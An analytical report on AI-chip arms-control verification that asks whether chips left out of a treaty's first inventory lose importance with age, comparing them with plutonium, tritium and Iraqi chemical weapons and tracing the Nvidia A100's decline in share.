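# Do undeclared AI chips matter less as they age? Chip obsolescence and errors in an AI agreement's first inventory

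## What a baseline error is and how to measure its importance

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors, or GPUs, but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026), a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI hardware.

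Developers use these chips for training and inference. To train a model, the chips work through a very large body of text or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions are good. Thousands of chips may work on a single training run for months. Inference means running the finished model, whether to answer a question or to steer a software agent, and it continues for as long as anybody uses the model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing capacity in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training.

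Both jobs are measured in operations. One arithmetic operation on decimal numbers is a FLOP, and researchers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. The usual yardstick for hardware is Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, which can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A mixed stock with the capacity of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), however many chips it contains. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a running estimate of how many chips the main designers have sold, uses 8-bit numbers for this conversion, but this usually doesn't change how two chips compare.

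### Why an agreement would begin with an inventory

Governments that wanted to limit AI by treaty would find chips easier to control than most other inputs to a model, because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas methods spread as papers and files. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study for the Existential Risk Observatory of how such treaties could be enforced, points out that one company makes all the machines for the most advanced lithography, three make the necessary memory, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Governments could therefore track each new chip from the factory to an inspected data centre.

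Chips that already exist when the agreement starts are harder to bring under control, because the agreement would rely on owners to declare most of them. The baseline declaration is the opening inventory of these chips and their locations, and the baseline error is the difference between what a party declared and what it had. The error may come from concealment or bad bookkeeping. Hidden chips are those that predate the agreement, do not appear in the declaration and remain in the party's possession.

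Nuclear arms control begins in the same way. According to Baker (2023), *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, states report the amount and location of all their nuclear material, inspectors check the accounts at the reported sites, and a separate effort, which relies on tips from intelligence agencies, looks for unreported sites. Inspectors first worked under rules that concentrated on declared facilities, and they repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon before governments tightened the rules. A first inventory of AI chips will probably be incomplete too.

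One argument is that a baseline error matters less each year. Chip designers keep improving their products, so a chip hidden today will be slow in five years compared with the ones everybody else is using. Chips also fail, and the owner of a hidden stock cannot replace them if the agreement tracks all new production. Hidden plutonium, by contrast, stays usable for millennia, and newer plutonium does not make it obsolete.

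No single author seems to have made the whole claim. Baker contributed the comparison with nuclear inventories and cautioned that any limit on training should keep covering dangerous runs as better algorithms lower the computation they need. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the hidden stock cannot grow if all later production is under control, so the search for hidden chips concerns only those that existed at the start. Epoch AI comes closest to the premise about newer chips when it observes, in a bookkeeping note, that the last two years of sales would make up a large majority of the world's capacity even if no chip ever wore out. It is more guarded there about the premise on failure, putting the life of AI hardware at several years but calling the exact figures controversial.

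Koopmanschap and Barten also reach a conclusion nearly opposite to the claim. They argue that as the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls, ever smaller hidden stocks become sufficient, and smaller stocks are harder to find.

### How large the error could be

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to gauge the scale of the problem. In that data, 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. These figures almost certainly count H100e, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google holds around 5 million H100e, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. China's share of just over 5% also fits the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten give for China.

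The other 4.5 million are chips that Epoch AI did not assign to any of the largest buyers, and most of them are not hidden. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the organization does not count chips building by building. It estimates how many each designer sold, assigns to the largest buyers as many as company accounts and analysts' reports support, and puts the rest in a category called "Other".

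This method identifies only seven buyers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's capacity in the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, had roughly 850,000 more, and the AI developer xAI had about 550,000. These seven companies account for the entire traced amount of 15.7 million, so an "untraced" chip seems to be one that belongs to anyone else.

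Of the remaining 4.5 million, the 1.12 million attributed to China belong to companies that Epoch AI groups together without naming. That leaves 3.36 million. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists their likely owners, including dozens of smaller cloud companies, the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States promote, firms that prefer to own their hardware, and scientific institutions such as the American national laboratories. Epoch AI's charts still show Tesla under "Other", even though the company told investors in 2025 that it had 120,000 H100e for training, so the label implies little secrecy.

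Koopmanschap and Barten accept most of this. They expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, and they use that million as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. The ceiling is very rough, because a single accounting error can be just as large. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had not been properly subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". Its *Changelog* (2026) puts the error at around 1 million H100e, or 5% of the world total. The error was unintentional, and a national authority compiling its first declaration could easily make a similar one.

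Smuggled chips give a better idea of what an undeclared stock looks like. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China by the end of 2025 in breach of American export controls, about 3% of the world's capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate assumes that Nvidia did not book these chips as sales to its largest customers, so they are probably part of the 3.36 million. The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, resembles a failed inventory on a small scale. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI converts the missing 50,000 into about 111,000 H100e. The suspicion that they went to China is unproven.

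A government could declare smuggled chips, so they won't necessarily be missing from the inventory. Their resale is legal inside China. But the government would first have to find them, and many passed through small dealers. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

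A baseline declaration must also give the chips' locations, and much less is publicly known about those. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the large data centres Epoch AI has identified house only 15% of the 20.2 million. They judge that satellites and other means would find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if the owner did not try to hide them. If the owner did try, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. These judgements rest on a single open-source analysis of what satellites can see, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

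### Two measures of importance

Suppose, then, that a party has hidden some chips. How much they matter depends on what one compares them with, and there are two sensible comparisons. Relative weight sets the hidden chips against all the declared ones:

Relative weight = N · p · s(t) / D(t)

Here N is the number of hidden chips, p is the capacity of each in H100e, s(t) is the surviving share (the fraction still working t years after the agreement begins), and D(t) is the total capacity of declared chips at that time, also in H100e.

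Absolute weight sets the hidden chips against a job:

Absolute weight = N · p · s(t) · u · T / K(t)

K(t) is the computation, in FLOP, that a specified dangerous task needs at time t, and T is the time available for it. Utilisation, u, is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in real work, where they spend much of their time waiting for data. The units match if T is in seconds and the capacity N · p · s(t) is converted from H100e to FLOP per second, at 9.9×10^14 FLOP per second for each H100e. An absolute weight of 1 means that the hidden chips have exactly enough capacity to finish the task in the time available.

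Which measure is more useful depends on the worry. If the worry is a race, in which a cheating party secretly builds better models than everybody else, relative weight matters most, because a party with a thousandth of the world's capacity is unlikely to win. Absolute weight is the better guide to the risk from a model that could do serious harm however much capacity others have, such as one that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. Relative weight still has some bearing on this second worry, because declared chips can be used for defence, for instance to find and repair software flaws before a hidden model exploits them.

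A standard example makes the measures easier to compare. Let a party hide 100,000 H100s on the day an agreement begins. That is close to the Megaspeed gap and to the stock implied by the Chinese listings, and it lies at the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten could not exclude for a single concealed site. With p = 1, every chip working and utilisation at 40%, this example stock does

100,000 × 9.9×10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4×10^19 FLOP a second,

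or about 1.25×10^27 FLOP in a year. By Epoch AI's reckoning a developer with ten times as many chips could carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, all at once, so the example stock could manage a few. The proposed agreements that set a strict ceiling on training place it between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, in the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. The example stock would reach the lowest of those ceilings in about seven hours and the highest in under ten months.

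The error looks far less alarming in relative terms, at 0.5% of the world's 20.2 million H100e. It would be 9% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese companies, so a rival who looked only at one party's declaration might find it more alarming. The 0.5% would shrink quickly if present trends continued. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, and grew 2.6-fold over the latest year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The ownership shares behind the world total run only to the end of 2025, so that total is already well out of date.

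The 4.6 in Li's title refers to a different unit, the capacity to run AI agents, which depends on a chip's memory and connections as well as its speed at arithmetic. The Russian trade report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) explains that in Epoch AI's model, Nvidia's recent GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 (a later version of the H100) for this kind of work. In a test with one real AI model, however, the GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output. Old chips thus fall behind faster in inference than a comparison in H100e suggests, though how much faster is uncertain.

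The table follows the example stock for three years. Declared capacity starts at 20 million H100e and grows 2.6-fold a year. The other two rates are placeholders: one hidden chip in ten fails each year, and algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for the task by two-thirds each year. The task initially requires 1.25×10^28 FLOP, ten times what the stock can do in a year, and T is one year.

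| Years since the start | Surviving share | Relative weight | Computation the task needs (FLOP) | Absolute weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.5% | 1.25×10^28 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.17% | 4.2×10^27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.06% | 1.4×10^27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.02% | 4.6×10^26 | 1.97 |

The hidden chips' relative weight falls by a factor of 24, while their absolute weight rises almost twentyfold. On the day of the declaration, they would have needed ten years to do the task. By the third year, they can do it in about six months, even though more than a quarter of them are broken.

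This does not depend on the particular numbers. Suppose hidden chips fail at a steady rate λ, declared capacity grows at a rate g, and the computation needed for the task falls at a rate a. Relative weight then changes as e^(−(g+λ)t) and absolute weight as e^((a−λ)t). The rate g does not appear in the expression for absolute weight because new chips do not reduce what the old ones can compute. New chips may even raise a, if researchers use them to find better algorithms. If an agreement stopped chip production, g would fall to zero, and relative weight, like absolute weight, could fall only through hidden chips failing.

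The premise about newer chips therefore supports the claim only where relative weight is the right measure. Otherwise, the claim depends on chips failing faster than algorithms improve. At the rate of algorithmic progress assumed in the table, more than two-thirds of the surviving hidden chips would have to fail each year for their absolute weight to decline.

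## Plutonium, tritium and nerve agent: stocks that last and stocks that decay

The claim that a baseline error matters less over time depends heavily on a contrast with plutonium in how long a hidden stock stays useful. Baker compared nuclear and AI treaties in detail but did not draw that contrast. His appendix lists four other differences. Governments have seen what nuclear weapons do, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to weapons grade scatter particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and nothing comparable escapes from a data centre. Inspectors of AI may have to judge compliance from limited access to code, chips or models. And very few companies make advanced chips, whereas uranium sources and nuclear facilities are widespread. Baker leaves open how much inspection AI would need and how much sensitive information inspectors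 would have to see.

Arms control has dealt with materials that last for millennia and others that spoil within a year, so it offers some experience to compare with chips.

### Why a plutonium error does not fade

Plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers want, has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Uranium-235, the other main weapon material, has a half-life of about 700 million years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that somebody could make a bomb. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. A party that hid 8 kg of plutonium would lose about 12 grams to decay in fifty years.

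The surviving share therefore stays at practically 100% for as long as any treaty is likely to last, and the amount a bomb needs stays the same, so the absolute weight of the hidden plutonium doesn't change. Its relative weight doesn't change either if governments only stop making more, because a ban on new production would freeze existing stocks at their present high level, as a 2020 essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out. If governments also dismantled their declared weapons, the relative weight would rise, because material for ten hidden bombs matters far more when no declared warheads remain than when there are thousands.

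Newer plutonium also doesn't make older plutonium obsolete. American energy officials acknowledged in 1989 that storage sites and outmoded weapons held enough plutonium for thousands of new arms, according to Smith's *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (1989), a Washington Post report. The treaty that had just abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles let both sides reuse plutonium from the discarded warheads in new ones, and Senator Jesse Helms attacked the treaty partly for that reason.

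Finished weapon parts, however, age. The most important part is the pit, the hollow plutonium core of a warhead's first stage, or primary (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2023). Each plutonium atom that decays damages the metal around it, although the metal partly repairs itself. If this changed how a pit behaves during implosion, an old warhead might perform badly.

In 2006 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, announced that the country's weapons laboratories estimated most pits would last at least 85 years. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, reviewed the work and found that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the rest had clear remedies. Livermore, one of the laboratories, later examined plutonium samples it had artificially aged to the equivalent of 150 years. In a report republished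 by the Los Alamos Study Group, a Livermore chemist described "no alarming trends".

JASON sounded less confident in 2019. In a letter that the NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress, it found no impending problem but warned that the computer models might not be valid for aged pits. It criticised the laboratories for giving research on ageing too little priority and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. By the time of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), researchers had compared new and aged plutonium directly. They had observed some effects of age since 2010, but the changes were gradual and did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance.

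A lot of money depends on these findings. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that the NNSA's provisional cost estimate for one new pit plant is $25 billion, and that the agency has withheld JASON's full report. The dispute makes little difference to a baseline inventory, because even pits that lasted only 85 years, the laboratories' lower figure, would outlast most treaties. A pit's "lifetime" ends when ageing reduces a particular weapon's performance margin by an unacceptable amount, but the plutonium is still weapons material, and its owner can melt it down and cast a new pit. Explosives, plastics and other parts of a warhead also deteriorate, so a hidden warhead needs maintenance that hidden metal does not.

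### Tritium as a built-in deadline

Modern warheads also contain tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that decays quickly. A small amount inside the pit undergoes fusion during the explosion and releases neutrons that boost the yield. IEER, an American research institute, puts the amount at about four grams per warhead. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5% of it decays each year, and an arsenal of 10,000 warheads needs around 2.2 kg of fresh tritium annually to replace what is lost. According to SIPRI's essay, the yield of Britain's Trident warhead would drop from about 100 kilotons to 0.3 without tritium.

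In 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, proposed with Thomas Davies, Milton Hoenig and Paul Leventhal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop making tritium, so that their arsenals would have to shrink as the gas decayed. Mark called this a "built-in deadline" for negotiated cuts. At first each side could top up its warheads from reserves. Once those ran out, it would have to take tritium from some warheads to refill others, and the number of fully working warheads would fall by about 5.5% a year. The Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, estimated that the two sides would have to retire up to half of their 25,000 warheads.

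The proposal came at a helpful time, because every American plant for making plutonium, tritium and highly enriched uranium was then shut and needed extensive repair. The Department of Energy wanted up to $52 billion over twenty years for new and upgraded facilities. *The Tritium Factor*, published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, describes a workshop on the proposal, held when some people saw the coming tritium shortage as a threat to deterrence and others saw it as an opening for arms control.

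Some groups that wanted arms control, including the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Federation of American Scientists, supported a halt to plutonium production but opposed one for tritium, because it might not affect American and Soviet weapons equally. Scientists at Livermore said that a government could design weapons that used little or no tritium, or could secretly make a small but useful amount in civilian or naval reactors. Linton Brooks of the National Security Council staff called the idea "a technical solution to a political problem", since decay would force reductions whether or not they made anybody safer. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1989) argued that letting American tritium run out without a matching Soviet cut would be unilateral disarmament. That is a fair objection to leaving the reactors shut, but it doesn't apply to a treaty that bound both sides.

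Governments never adopted the plan, and the United States eventually learned to make tritium in commercial power reactors. The idea has kept some supporters. Kalinowski and Colschen (1995), in *International control of tritium to prevent horizontal proliferation*, proposed adding tritium to a future ban on producing weapons material. They analysed every way someone could divert more than one gram a year, about a quarter of what IEER assumes for one warhead. SIPRI's 2020 essay revived the proposal for a freeze but conceded that India and Pakistan might have weapons that contain no tritium.

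The essay also argues that secretly hoarding tritium would be pointless because it constantly decays. This seems too strong. Suppose a party hides 400 grams, enough for 100 warheads, on the day a freeze begins. After 12.3 years, tritium's half-life, the hidden stock can still supply 50 warheads, and it is as large relative to honest parties' stocks as it was at the start, because theirs have also halved.

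### What inspectors discounted in Iraq

Inspectors have also had to decide how much an old gap in an inventory still mattered. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical weapons. Two successive inspectorates, UNSCOM and UNMOVIC, compared Iraq's declarations with the evidence of what it had produced, fired and destroyed, but never reconciled the two. In March 2003 UNMOVIC reviewed the remaining gaps agent by agent and assessed, among other things, whether the missing weapons would still work.

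One gap consisted of about 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 aerial bombs, which would have held some 40 tonnes of sarin and closely related nerve agents. Iraqi documents showed that these agents averaged less than 60% purity when new. Within three to twelve months, their purity fell below 40%, the minimum that Iraq's quality control accepted. Iraq had filled the warheads for immediate use, and some had leaked. UNMOVIC concluded that any remaining weapons were unlikely to be viable after more than a decade.

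UNMOVIC reached the opposite view on mustard, an older agent that blisters the skin and lungs. Iraq could not account for 550 artillery shells, which would have contained only a couple of tonnes, or for as many as 450 bombs containing about 70 tonnes more. In February 2003, inspectors drilled into ten old mustard shells left at a former weapons plant (UNMOVIC, 2004). The mustard inside was still highly pure after at least twelve years in storage. UNMOVIC therefore remained concerned about the 550 missing shells, more so than about 40 tonnes of sarin.

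They needed to know a lot about the missing stock to make that judgement. It would have been wrong to discount all of Iraq's old chemical weapons. *Claims and evaluations of Iraq's proscribed weapons* quotes a 1998 UNSCOM paper that saw "no possibility" that weapons from the mid-1980s remained, but points out that mustard was an exception. Even for a single agent, the judgement could depend on how well Iraq had made it. Iraq said that it had dumped 1.5 tonnes of VX, another nerve agent, and UNMOVIC thought the exact tonnage less important than whether the VX had been good enough to store. To avoid storing perishable agent, Iraq also turned from 1988 to weapons that its troops would finish preparing only shortly before use.

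A gap in the accounts did not prove that Iraq had a hidden stock, either. An Iraqi inquiry blamed the missing mustard shells on approximate bookkeeping. After the invasion that month, American-led searchers found scattered old munitions but no stockpile.

### Decay, obsolescence and a moving requirement

The table compares these stocks with AI chips. The third column refers to the amount a party needs for one weapon or, for chips, one dangerous task.

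| Stock | Condition after about 12 years | Amount needed | Absolute weight of a hidden stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium-239 | More than 99.9% left | Fixed, or nearly so | Flat |
| Mustard in Iraqi shells | Still of high purity | Fixed | Roughly flat |
| Tritium | Half left | Fixed for a given warhead design | Halves every 12.3 years |
| Iraqi sarin | Probably useless | Fixed | Close to zero, perhaps within a year or two |
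| AI chips | Depends on how often they fail | Falls as methods improve | Rises if methods improve faster than chips fail |

Sarin and tritium lose their value because they break down. Chips can also fail physically, but people who call a chip obsolete mostly mean that someone else has a better one, which reduces its relative computing power but not its absolute computing power. Fissile material is largely free of both physical decay and obsolescence.

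Chips also differ from every other stock in the table because algorithmic progress keeps reducing the number a party needs. The IAEA, by comparison, has used its 8 kg figure for plutonium for decades. Livermore raised the nearest nuclear parallel when it objected to the tritium freeze. It argued that designers who learned to use less tritium could keep more warheads working on the same shrinking supply. Warhead designers have reason to move slowly, though. JASON warned in its 2019 letter that some changes could take a warhead too far from the designs that the United States had proved in underground tests, which it no longer conducts. AI researchers, by contrast, can and routinely do try new training methods on small models first.

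Applying these materials' decay rates to the example stock of 100,000 H100s shows how much the moving requirement matters. Assume again that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a task by two-thirds each year. If the chips failed at the rate at which tritium decays, 94,500 would be left after a year, and the stock's absolute weight would have grown 2.8-fold. Iraqi sarin decayed faster, losing a third of its purity (from 60% to 40%) in three to twelve months. If the hidden stock lost a third of its chips every twelve months, its absolute weight would still double each year. If a third of the remaining chips failed every three months, its absolute weight would fall by about 40% a year.

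## The Nvidia A100: how far one chip generation has fallen behind

Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020. It was the company's leading AI chip until late 2022, when the H100 began to replace it, and by September 2023 Nvidia was describing A100 sales as the "tail end" of that generation, according to Epoch AI. Two more generations have followed. If newer chips make a hidden stock unimportant, a party that hid A100s in 2022 should gain little from them now.

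### Four generations compared

The A100 figures in the table below come from Nvidia's data sheet. The memory figures for the H100 and B200 come from *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of reference pages by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, and those for Rubin come from Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry. The power ratings for the H100 and B200 are the ones Epoch AI uses in its sales estimates. "Dense" throughput is the chip's speed when it carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises higher "sparse" figures, which apply when the chip can skip some of them.

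| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipped | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| Dense 16-bit throughput (trillion FLOP a second) | 312 | 990 | about 2,500 | – |
| Lowest-precision format for decimal numbers | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | 4-bit |
| Memory | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 180 GB | up to 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1.6 to 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | up to 22 |
| Maximum power | 250 to 400 W | 700 W | 1,200 W | – |
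| 16-bit operations per joule (trillion) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.1 | – |

The B200's throughput is calculated from Epoch AI's rating of about 2.5 H100e per chip, which is for the version Nvidia sells in complete racks. That version is about 10% faster than a B200 bought on its own. Some of Rubin's entries are blank because its headline figure, up to 50,000 trillion operations a second, is for sparse 4-bit arithmetic and can't be compared with the other chips' dense 16-bit figures. The A100's energy figure is based on the 400-watt model.

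In plain 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 is eight times as fast as the A100. A job that kept 1,000 B200s busy for a month would take 1,000 A100s eight months. The B200 also draws three times as much power, so it does only about 2.7 times as much computation per unit of energy. Switching to newer chips therefore helps an operator who is short of sockets much more than one who is short of electricity.

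Number formats widen both gaps. Models can run on quite imprecise arithmetic, and a chip can usually do about twice as many operations a second when the numbers are half as long. The A100 can multiply 8-bit whole numbers at double speed, which helps with inference, but it has no circuits for 8-bit decimal numbers, which suit training better because they cover a much wider range of sizes. Epoch AI understands that major developers now widely train in 8-bit formats. Its conversion to H100e uses the A100's speed on whole numbers, which gives a rating of 0.32 H100e. For 8-bit training, the A100 would have to use 16-bit arithmetic and would be worth half that. At 4 bits, the B200 reaches 9,000 trillion operations a second, 29 times the A100's speed at 16 bits. A developer can still store a model in 4-bit form on an A100 and expand the numbers just before multiplying them, but this only saves memory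 and doesn't speed up the arithmetic.

Memory often limits inference more than arithmetic does. To produce each new fragment of text, the chip must read most or all of the numbers the model uses for that step, and it spends much of its time waiting for them. The B200 reads its memory four times as fast as the better A100, and Rubin eleven times as fast. The amount of memory matters too, because a model with 70 billion internal numbers takes up 140 GB at 16 bits each. That fits on one B200 but needs two of the larger A100s or four of the smaller ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, but the delay before a read begins has not improved at all.

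When a model is spread over several chips, the links between them also affect performance. Nvidia connects 72 chips of the B200's generation, Blackwell, so closely that they can serve one very large model together. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, benchmarked such racks against H100s. According to a summary on SemiWiki, an industry forum, the Blackwell racks produce 9.7 to 65 times as much text per dollar, depending on how quickly users want their answers. These figures are second-hand and apply to some of the largest models. The summary adds that the benefit shrinks when a server handles very few requests at very high speed, because the work then fits in an ordinary eight-chip machine. Still, anyone serving millions of customers has far more reason to stop using old chips than the table suggests.

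Unlike the A100's other disadvantages, the loss of software support will come on a particular date. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips, and ended support for the V100, the A100's 2017 predecessor. On the same schedule, the A100 would lose support around 2028. It would still run on older versions of CUDA, but its owner would have to adapt new models and tools to them without Nvidia's help. A government with a few good engineers could probably do this.

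### How many A100s exist, and what share they hold

Epoch AI's sales table begins in early 2022. Its quarterly estimates add up to about 900,000 A100s by the end of 2023, with low and high totals of 690,000 and 1.16 million. Nvidia also sold about 120,000 A800s, a version with slower links that it made for China until the American government banned it in October 2023. Together, the A100s and A800s equal roughly 320,000 H100e.

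In 2022 these A100s made up 81% of the capacity in the table, but by the end of October 2025 they made up 1.8%. Some 16.5 million H100e had been sold by September 2025. At the latest annual growth rate, 2.6-fold, the total would reach about 43 million by September 2026, and the A100s would be under 1% of it even if every one still worked. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about six times the capacity of all these A100s.

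Both shares in this comparison are uncertain. The table has no 2022 figures for AMD, Amazon or Huawei, whose chips account for a quarter of the capacity it lists for early 2024. If they had a similar share in 2022, the A100's share was closer to 60%. The table also omits the first year and a half of A100 sales, but even if Nvidia sold another million in that time, A100s would be only about 1.5% of today's total.

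The fall from 81% to 1.8% is a factor of 46. Most of it comes from the A100's share of the number of chips, which has dropped from 84% to about 5%, a factor of 17. The usual explanation, that newer chips are better, accounts for a smaller part, since the average chip in the table has become 2.7 times as powerful since 2022. Multiplying the two factors gives 46.

Part of the factor of 17 comes from adding new companies to the table in 2024. Counting only Nvidia's chips avoids that problem, and growth in the number of chips still matters more than improvement in each chip. The A100's share of Nvidia's capacity fell 30-fold, about ninefold because Nvidia sold more chips and 3.4-fold because they were better. The average chip has improved much less than the top chip because buyers also took large numbers of small ones, such as Google's TPU v5e, which has about a fifth of an H100's capacity.

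Better chips alone would have cut the A100's share only about threefold in three years. An agreement that let companies improve their designs but not sell many more chips would therefore remove most of the effect that makes baseline errors matter less over time.

Without such a limit, turnover is fast. New flagship chips come to make up most of Nvidia's existing computing power within three years, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Blackwell was much faster, making up 56% of all the Nvidia capacity in the sales table by the end of October 2025, about a year after the first deliveries.

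If a party had hidden 100,000 A100s in 2022, the chips would have equalled 11% of the capacity in the table for that year, and they would be less than 0.1% of the world's capacity today. But if none had failed, they could still do about 3.9×10^26 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, as much as in 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2×10^25 FLOP by most estimates, and OpenAI reportedly did it on about 25,000 A100s.

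### What the market thinks of old chips

Companies that own AI chips have to decide how long the chips will be useful, because they spread the purchase cost over that time in their accounts. A longer life means a smaller cost each year and a higher reported profit. Microsoft has used six years for its servers since 2022, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, has done the same since 2023. Meta lengthened its figure to five and a half years in January 2025. That same month, Amazon cut the life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was developing so quickly.

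In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused the big technology companies of inflating their earnings by depreciating chips over too many years. He thought two to three years was realistic and estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that the four to six years its customers usually assume matched experience, and that A100s were still heavily used. The head of CoreWeave said that its A100s were fully booked, and that it had re-leased a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price when their contract ended.

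They all had a financial stake in the dispute. Burry had bet against Nvidia's shares, Nvidia wants its customers to keep buying, and CoreWeave assumes a six-year life in its accounts. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of Nvidia's AI chips at three to six years, so either side could be right.

Burry's argument is reasonable if supply keeps up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 among the chips that companies bought. If nothing else affected prices, an old chip would lose a third of its value each year, because a buyer could get the same capacity from new chips for that much less. After three years it would be worth 30% of its original price, while a company depreciating it over six years would still carry it on its books at 50%.

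But supply did not keep up with demand in 2026, and a chip can become more expensive as it ages when supply is short. Demand for AI-generated text seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between January and May, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic buying up capacity. Before this rise, smaller cloud companies charged very roughly $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $2 to $3 for an H100.

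One deal shows how much buyers would pay for capacity that wasn't new. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year, possibly well above the usual price, to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of a newer site. Colossus 1 is a data centre of about 300,000 H100e that xAI began filling with H100s in 2024.

People who call a chip obsolete often mean only that new purchases have fallen, but a chip can stay in use after that. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), but H100s were still running in data centres all over the world. Sales of older chips can also rise after a new generation arrives. In spring 2025 Nvidia called the move to Blackwell "nearly complete", and the next quarter its sales of H100s and H200s went up.

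The A100 has moved to less demanding work. Baseten's *GPU Architecture Generations*, a guide by a company that runs models for customers, finds A100s mainly in low-traffic or older systems. Researchers still use them heavily. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts 15,327 mentions of the A100 in research papers, almost unchanged from the year before, against 9,823 for the H100 and H200 combined and 902 for the Blackwell chips. Papers appear long after researchers buy the hardware, so these counts are weak evidence of where the newest work happens. Mentions of the V100 fell by 34%, which suggests that researchers do eventually stop using a generation of chips, though in this case nearly a decade after its release.

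### Why a hidden chip outlives its commercial value

Keeping an old chip running costs little. A data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips once cooling and other equipment are included, so an A100 at full load accounts for about 0.8 kilowatts. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs $560 a year, for a chip that cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. Even at a dollar an hour, an A100 rented out full-time would bring in more than $8,000 a year.

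Replacing A100s just to save electricity would rarely make sense. One B200, at about $37,000, does the work of eight A100s and would cut the electricity bill by about $2,800 a year, so it would take 13 years to pay for itself. If the work can use 4-bit numbers, one B200 can replace 29 A100s and pay for itself in about two and a half years. These estimates leave out servers, repairs and staff. A cloud company may still retire its A100s much sooner, because its rack space and power are limited and it would earn more by using them for newer chips.

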